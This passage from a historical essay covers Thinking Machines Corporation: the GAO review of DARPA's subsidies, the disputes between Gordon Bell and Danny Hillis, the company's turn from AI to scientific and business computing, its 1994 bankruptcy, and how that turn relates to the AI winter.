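GAO accepted that laboratories needed quick access to new computers but found no good reason to limit the program to machines DARPA had helped develop. Researchers and manufacturers told GAO that two or three copies at key sites were enough to test a prototype. DARPA had placed many more, and GAO considered the CM-2 and CM-200 refinements of the CM-1, not new designs. Kendall Square Research, nCUBE and MasPar, which made rival machines, had received no such help. DARPA officials answered that they had opened the program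 to other manufacturers in January 1992 and had paid for improvements to two Kendall Square computers. GAO replied that improvements were not comparable to new machines and that nobody had yet received a computer under the wider program.

Gordon Bell, who had funded the prize that Mobil's program won, called Thinking Machines "a massive failure" in an interview, *Gordon Bell Makes His Case* (McCormack, 1993). He said the company had absorbed $350 million to $500 million from DARPA, investors and government customers. He argued that laboratories worked on parallel computing because money was available for it, and that scientists were afraid to admit how little the machines produced. He thought a laboratory spending $10 million to $30 million would get about as much work from a conventional supercomputer as from a parallel machine with eight times the theoretical speed.

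Bell was a consultant to Kendall Square, and Intel accused him in its reply of lobbying for the company. McCormack also presented Bell with the position of Stephen Squires, the DARPA manager who had chosen Thinking Machines in 1984. Squires maintained that the agency had never forced anyone to use a particular computer and was no longer funding only Intel and Thinking Machines. It had just arranged a $20 million contract with MasPar.

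Hillis replied that almost all the money had come from sales. Government research contracts had brought in only about $2.3 million a year, he said, and the company had won its government sales in competition with other manufacturers. Most customers had ordered again, and users were queuing for time on the machines at Los Alamos. Bell counted every government purchase as a cost to taxpayers, whereas Hillis counted these purchases as sales, presumably including those DARPA had subsidized.

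The evidence on performance supports Bell, though less strongly than he claimed. GAO found that massively parallel computers had outperformed conventional supercomputers on only a few applications, and the NSA later found much the same. Hillis has a better case on repeat orders, since the Naval Research Laboratory and NASA both returned to buy a CM-5, mostly with their own agencies' money.

A subsidized sale shows that the customer had some interest in the machine, because the site usually had to run and maintain it and its researchers had to learn a new way of programming. It does not show that the customer would have paid the full price. Subsidies alone cannot explain why scientists replaced AI researchers as the main customers, since DARPA had also subsidized most sales of the CM-1, which the company had built for AI.

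### Where the company made money

Some customers had no connection to DARPA. Dow Jones used a Connection Machine for DowQuest, a service that took questions in English and searched more than 175 publications for articles that answered them. The CM-1 had lacked the memory for this kind of search. American Express bought two machines. By the early 1990s large companies were looking for patterns in their customers' buying habits, and their ordinary computers could take days to answer a single question.

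In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), Hillis said the commercial uses of the company's work included seismic processing, text search, data mining, chip design, cryptology and the modeling of fluid flow. Astronomy, climate modeling and quantum chromodynamics were exciting when they produced a result for the cover of *Nature*, he said, "but we never made money on them." Physics had first drawn the company toward numerical work, but it brought prestige rather than profit. Several of the commercial uses were industrial simulation, while text search and data mining were closer to the company's original interest in finding things in large collections of facts. By 1992 industry analysts were predicting that growth would come from business, but the company was slow to pursue that market.

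### From profit to bankruptcy

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, earning $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. It then signed a ten-year lease on its offices for $6 million a year. In 1990, it led the market for parallel supercomputers, with sales of about $65 million.

According to Taubes, the Bush administration ended the subsidies after the newspaper story, and the company had to compete in an open market for the first time. The payments for the Navy's and NASA's CM-5s fit this account, because DARPA still helped place the machines but paid very little for them. The company lost $17 million in 1992.

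The CM-5 was in trouble for other reasons, so the loss does not reliably show how much demand there was without subsidies. The microprocessors the company had chosen were not ready, so some machines shipped with older, slower ones. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when it was announced, and Intel, Kendall Square and others were starting to ship faster machines. Cray and IBM were also developing parallel computers.

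Hillis blamed Cray in *No future for Thinking Machines*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016. He said Cray had got the government to forbid exports of the Connection Machine and to buy only supercomputers compatible with those it already had, which were mostly Cray's. He said another rule required each Department of Energy laboratory to have a different kind of machine, so Thinking Machines could sell the department only one.

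This account is doubtful as it stands, though Cray may well have lobbied against a competitor. GAO interviewed both companies in 1992 and 1993, and its report describes a federal program that favored Thinking Machines and doesn't mention such rules. In 1993 Hillis himself named the Department of Energy among his main government customers. He also recalled that Cray went bankrupt a few years later, but Cray Research never did. The bankrupt company was Cray Computer Corporation, which Seymour Cray founded after leaving Cray Research. The rules Hillis remembered may have been real but narrower, perhaps applying only to the CM-5.

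New management turned to business customers and looked for a partner. Sun and IBM were interested but did not want the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent. In August 1994 Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection. In *Difficult times post-Thinking Machines*, Hillis recalled that the company sold its hardware business to Sun and eventually its software business to Oracle.

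## What the company said and what its staff remembered

In advertisements for the CM-1 from about 1986, Thinking Machines described itself as "devoted to the application of parallel processing and artificial intelligence technologies." In a 1989 press release for the CM-2a, a smaller version of the CM-2, the company said it "was formed to apply parallel processing techniques" to data-intensive computing "in business and science." *Thinking Machines Corporation*, the MIT students' history, quotes both statements.

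The second statement left AI out of the company's past as well as its plans, and its account of the past was wrong. In a 1984 memo, research director Howard Resnikoff had listed the company's main interests as reasoning, knowledge representation, language understanding, signal processing and machine vision.

The students take the new wording as a sign of the turn to scientific computing, but the company put business before science, and "data-intensive" describes a search through a firm's records at least as well as it describes a simulation. The term also distinguished the company from Cray, which Sheryl Handler, the president, reportedly did not see as a direct competitor, because the Connection Machine was meant for data-intensive applications rather than purely for calculation.

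The company's brochures changed more gradually. For the CM-1, it advertised programs that processed language and represented knowledge. The first CM-2 brochure, from about 1987, had four examples:

- working out which parts of a landscape are visible from which others, mainly for military use
- simulating a computer chip to check its design
- simulating the flow of a fluid
- finding documents that share keywords with one the user has chosen

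Thinking Machines used drug design, fluid flow and seismic waves as examples in its brochures for the CM-2a. It now named chemists, biologists, engineers, meteorologists, geologists and geophysicists as its users, and left out AI researchers.

The students count the four 1987 examples as consistent with AI because the programs relied mostly on symbolic techniques. That is a loose use of the term, since only the document search had much to do with language or knowledge. By 1987 the company was already advertising to chip designers and people who studied fluids, but with methods that suited its original hardware. Both sets of CM-2 brochures include fluid flow. In 1987 the company simulated it with Wolfram's cellular automata. By 1989 it was solving the standard equations, as most scientists did, so customers no longer had to adopt an unfamiliar method as well as a new kind of computer.

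### Three proposals for the company's future

Between these brochures, the staff argued about what to sell. Jim Bailey, the marketing director, wanted to turn to scientific computing, which already had many kinds of paying customers. He thought this was the only way the company could keep growing as fast as it wanted. Handler also wanted a wider range of customers. *Thinking Machines Corporation* quotes David Waltz, who ran the AI group, as saying that management had created "vast inertia and momentum in the direction of scientific computing."

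Others wanted to stay with AI. The students count Resnikoff among them and report that he did not consider the CM-1's faults a reason to give up the goal. Brewster Kahle, the engineer who had defended bit-serial processors, proposed concentrating on AI software, which would avoid the hardware problems.

Waltz and his colleague Craig Stanfill preferred a third option, which was to use the machine to search databases. Waltz argued that it had to appeal to large businesses, and that many kinds of business would pay for a computer that could automatically find useful information in their records. Both men worked in AI, and their plan would have given the AI group paying customers long before anyone built a thinking machine.

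Scientific computing won at first. According to Taubes, when managers later discussed a group to sell to businesses, the idea stalled in endless meetings. But after the bankruptcy the company survived by selling data-mining software, and the business magazine *Upside* reported in January 1996 that it had made a profit in each of its first four quarters as a software firm. Waltz and Stanfill's proposal therefore outlasted the other two. It might have been less profitable in 1987, because large companies seem to have started collecting such detailed customer data only later.

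### What Resnikoff wanted

Taubes describes Resnikoff very differently. In Taubes's account, Hillis and Handler wanted a machine designed strictly for AI research, while Resnikoff argued for a more flexible one that could run whatever customers needed for real problems. Resnikoff lost the argument after a year. He told Taubes that Hillis and Handler had made "emotional decisions", and that building the CM-1 for an AI "nonmarket" had set the company back three years.

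The two positions are compatible if Resnikoff wanted to pursue AI with a more general machine. The students report that he wanted to abandon the CM-1's architecture for a tree-structured one. The two accounts may also refer to different times. The argument Taubes describes began soon after the company opened in 1983, and Resnikoff left about two years after it ended, probably around 1986, so he can't have had much part in later debates about the CM-2.

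Where the accounts conflict, Taubes has the better evidence, because he quotes Resnikoff directly. The students list interviews with six other people, including Waltz, Kahle and Stanfill, but their only listed source from Resnikoff is the 1984 memo. In it he stated company policy, which he may have opposed. But he spoke to Taubes after the company had failed, when it was easy to say he had seen the trouble coming.

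Both accounts also have a broader slant. The students were adapting Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions, in which a community's shared framework runs into problems it cannot solve, and the community goes through a crisis and adopts a new framework. Using this theory encouraged them to present the company as more united behind AI at the start, and more completely converted to science at the end, than it probably was. Feynman and Wolfram were working on physics there by 1984, and AI research continued after the CM-2. The students also list no interview with Handler or Bailey, so they describe the case for scientific computing mainly through people who had wanted something else.

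Taubes was writing for a business magazine about a company that, in the words of his subtitle, "never grasped the basics". He looks for bad management and finds a great deal of it, relying partly on competitors and on Gordon Bell, who had a bet against Hillis. The students are more reliable on what the company wrote and when, while Taubes is more useful on quarrels among its leaders.

### How the change affected the staff

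Marvin Denicoff, a founder and vice president, said many of the AI researchers "didn't give a damn about how this was going to be paid for." Lew Tucker, a research director, told Taubes that the company's charter was "to build an interesting machine", not to work out the commercial profit. DARPA's support let the company work this way for several years.

Engineers who met customers were more likely to change their minds. The company sent them out with the CM-1s as "bidirectional spies", to learn how customers used the machines and tell customers what the company was planning. *Thinking Machines Corporation* quotes Kahle as saying that time at a customer's site changed engineers "in a religious way", because they saw the machine's fundamental flaws. Waltz called the CM-1's design "half-baked", and Stanfill thought it was "a toy" for many of its intended uses. Both were judging it as AI researchers,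 and they had lost confidence in the computer but not necessarily in AI. Stanfill recalled that many of the staff still believed in AI while designing the CM-2.

Taubes reports that Hillis and Handler were bitter about having to sell to scientists instead of AI researchers. He gives no source for this, and the remark he quotes from Hillis is instead a complaint about choosing business over science. Hillis complained of a world in which "the real money is in handling Wal-Mart's inventory" rather than in searching for the origins of the universe.

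Hillis later described a different disappointment in his interview for Web of Stories. He said he had started the company to get a machine for his own AI research, but ended up with a large business and little time to use the machine. He wanted to sell the company to IBM, but Handler refused. He had made a related point fifteen years earlier in Goertzel's profile, *Danny Hillis, Pragmatic Visionary* (2001). He said that once Thinking Machines became a real business, it had to be efficient, which made progress toward AI harder because creative work is exploratory and wasteful.

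This explanation does not depend on who the customers were, since a company selling AI to banks would have faced the same pressure. In *My reflections on Thinking Machines*, another of the 2016 recordings, Hillis said he was proud of the company but sad about how it ended, and blamed his own ignorance of business. Time may have softened his feelings, so these interviews do not rule out bitterness in 1989.

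The company began layoffs and froze salaries around the end of 1992, when the CM-5 was selling badly, about three years after it had dropped AI from its mission statement. The turn to science did not lead directly to the layoffs. Taubes connects only one senior employee's departure, Resnikoff's, with the argument over AI. In Taubes's account, Resnikoff had lost that argument because the company was too committed to AI.

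### The AI work that continued

Goertzel writes that Thinking Machines never had a coordinated program to make the Connection Machine think. Separate research groups worked on AI, fluid flow, immunology, genetics, astrophysics, financial analysis and much else. He is not reliable on the hardware, since he says every processor could act independently, which was not true of the CM-1 or CM-2. But if he is right about the research, the company had no central AI project to end when it changed its mission in 1989.

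Waltz's group worked on natural language and the representation of knowledge. Tucker studied how a computer could recognize objects and judge depth from a pair of images. The staff moved their document-search programs from the CM-1 to the CM-2 and improved them. Before the Web came into wide use, Kahle developed Wide Area Information Servers (WAIS), a system for searching collections of text over the Internet. Thiel writes in *Connection Machines Legacy* that searching for words anywhere in a text, as people now do on the Internet, first became possible on the Connection Machine.

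That claim is too broad, since other computers had searched the full text of documents earlier, though much more slowly. But it does show how some of the company's AI work continued under another name. Text search had begun as a task for an intelligent machine, and by the 1990s the company was selling related techniques as data mining.

### Was the company retreating from the AI winter?

An AI winter is a period in which AI loses funding, sales and reputation. *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a few years before the boom in AI business ended. Denicoff recognized that other companies were making AI products and "falling on their swords", and *Thinking Machines Corporation* reports that the company wanted to avoid being associated with them.

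Thinking Machines had reason to worry, because it had started much as some of those companies had. In the early 1980s, programmers left MIT's AI Laboratory to join Symbolics and LISP Machines Inc., which made computers built to run Lisp. According to Roland and Shiman, Minsky thought of selling the Connection Machine in the same way, through a company that would be a "halfway house between academia and industry."

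The dates, however, do not support the idea that the AI winter caused the turn to science:

| Year | Thinking Machines | Other AI firms and DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Holds a workshop on scientific computing; still has AI in its mission statement | DARPA moves to renew its contract with Teknowledge, an AI software firm |
| 1987 | Launches the CM-2 with optional floating-point units | The market for Lisp machines collapses; DARPA's budget for AI and robotics is $47 million |
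| 1989 | Has dropped AI from its mission statement | DARPA's budget for AI and robotics is below $31 million; Teknowledge merges with another firm |

The company had turned to numerical hardware before most of the damage to AI firms. DARPA's AI funding also held up better than its funding for parallel computers. In 1986 Congress and the White House forced large cuts on the agency, but the budget for Strategic Computing's AI program fell by less than a tenth, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and rose to $22.9 million the next year. The parallel computing budget for 1986 fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and for 1987 it was $20.7 million. A company following DARPA's money in those years would have had more reason to leave parallel computing than AI.

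The large cuts to AI came after September 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He believed AI lacked the fundamental ideas it needed, and compared the agency's efforts to rowing to the moon, which is impossible however many people row. He reduced spending on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment by applying stored rules, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. *AI winter* overstates the cuts by saying Strategic Computing canceled new AI spending in 1988, because Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and started programs in neural networks and machine learning.

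Schwartz thought parallel computers were far more promising than AI. In 1984 he had chaired a government panel that called the division between scientific and AI supercomputers "artificial." Thinking Machines could therefore present the same product to DARPA as a parallel computer, without mentioning AI. DARPA was still helping to place the company's machines at the time. No record shows that the company changed its wording for this reason, but the timing fits both this explanation and Denicoff's.

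Other firms lost business without giving up the AI label. Lisp-machine makers suffered because ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to replace their computers. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, both near Stanford University, had DARPA contracts to develop software that customers could use to build expert systems for almost any subject. IntelliCorp had begun as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to a program for planning gene-cloning experiments. It changed its name to sound more like a computer company when it applied to DARPA, a move toward the AI boom that contrasts with Thinking Machines' later retreat from the label. Neither firm produced the general software it had promised, and Schwartz told both not to expect further support once their contracts ended.

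IntelliCorp kept selling its software but worked mostly on expert systems designed for individual customers. Teknowledge returned to consulting and custom software. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main corporate investors, had wanted it to write expert systems in C instead of Lisp, much as scientists had wanted Fortran from Thinking Machines. Both firms changed their products or how they sold them, but Roland and Shiman do not report that either stopped describing its work as AI.

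DARPA is a closer parallel. At the end of the 1980s, Stephen Squires, who had chosen Thinking Machines for its first contract, drafted a plan for the second phase of Strategic Computing. In the original plan, machine intelligence was a separate level between the computers and the military applications. Squires moved it under the general heading of "software." DARPA never published his plan, so Thinking Machines cannot have been imitating a public announcement, though its managers knew Squires well. The company and its sponsor seem to have stopped emphasizing AI at about the same time.

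The AI winter may therefore explain why Thinking Machines removed AI from its mission statement rather than just adding science, but not why it had begun building machines for scientists several years earlier.

### Hillis's view in 2016

Hillis did not conclude that the original aim had been a mistake. He told Thiel in 2016 that neural networks had needed computers thousands of times faster, and much more data, than researchers had in the 1980s. He described neural networks as central to the company's original purpose, although his 1981 memo had focused on networks of facts. The later success of neural networks may have affected how he remembered that purpose.

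The speed came partly from graphics processors, chips that apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. Hillis called them "basically little Connection Machines." He now considered pattern recognition "kind of a solved problem if you have a big enough computer," but thought intelligence also required reasoning through chains of facts, which most neural networks did not yet do. He suggested that researchers might next combine pattern recognition with this kind of reasoning. Since then, companies have trained far larger neural networks that can answer questions in ordinary language, write software and prove new mathematical theorems.
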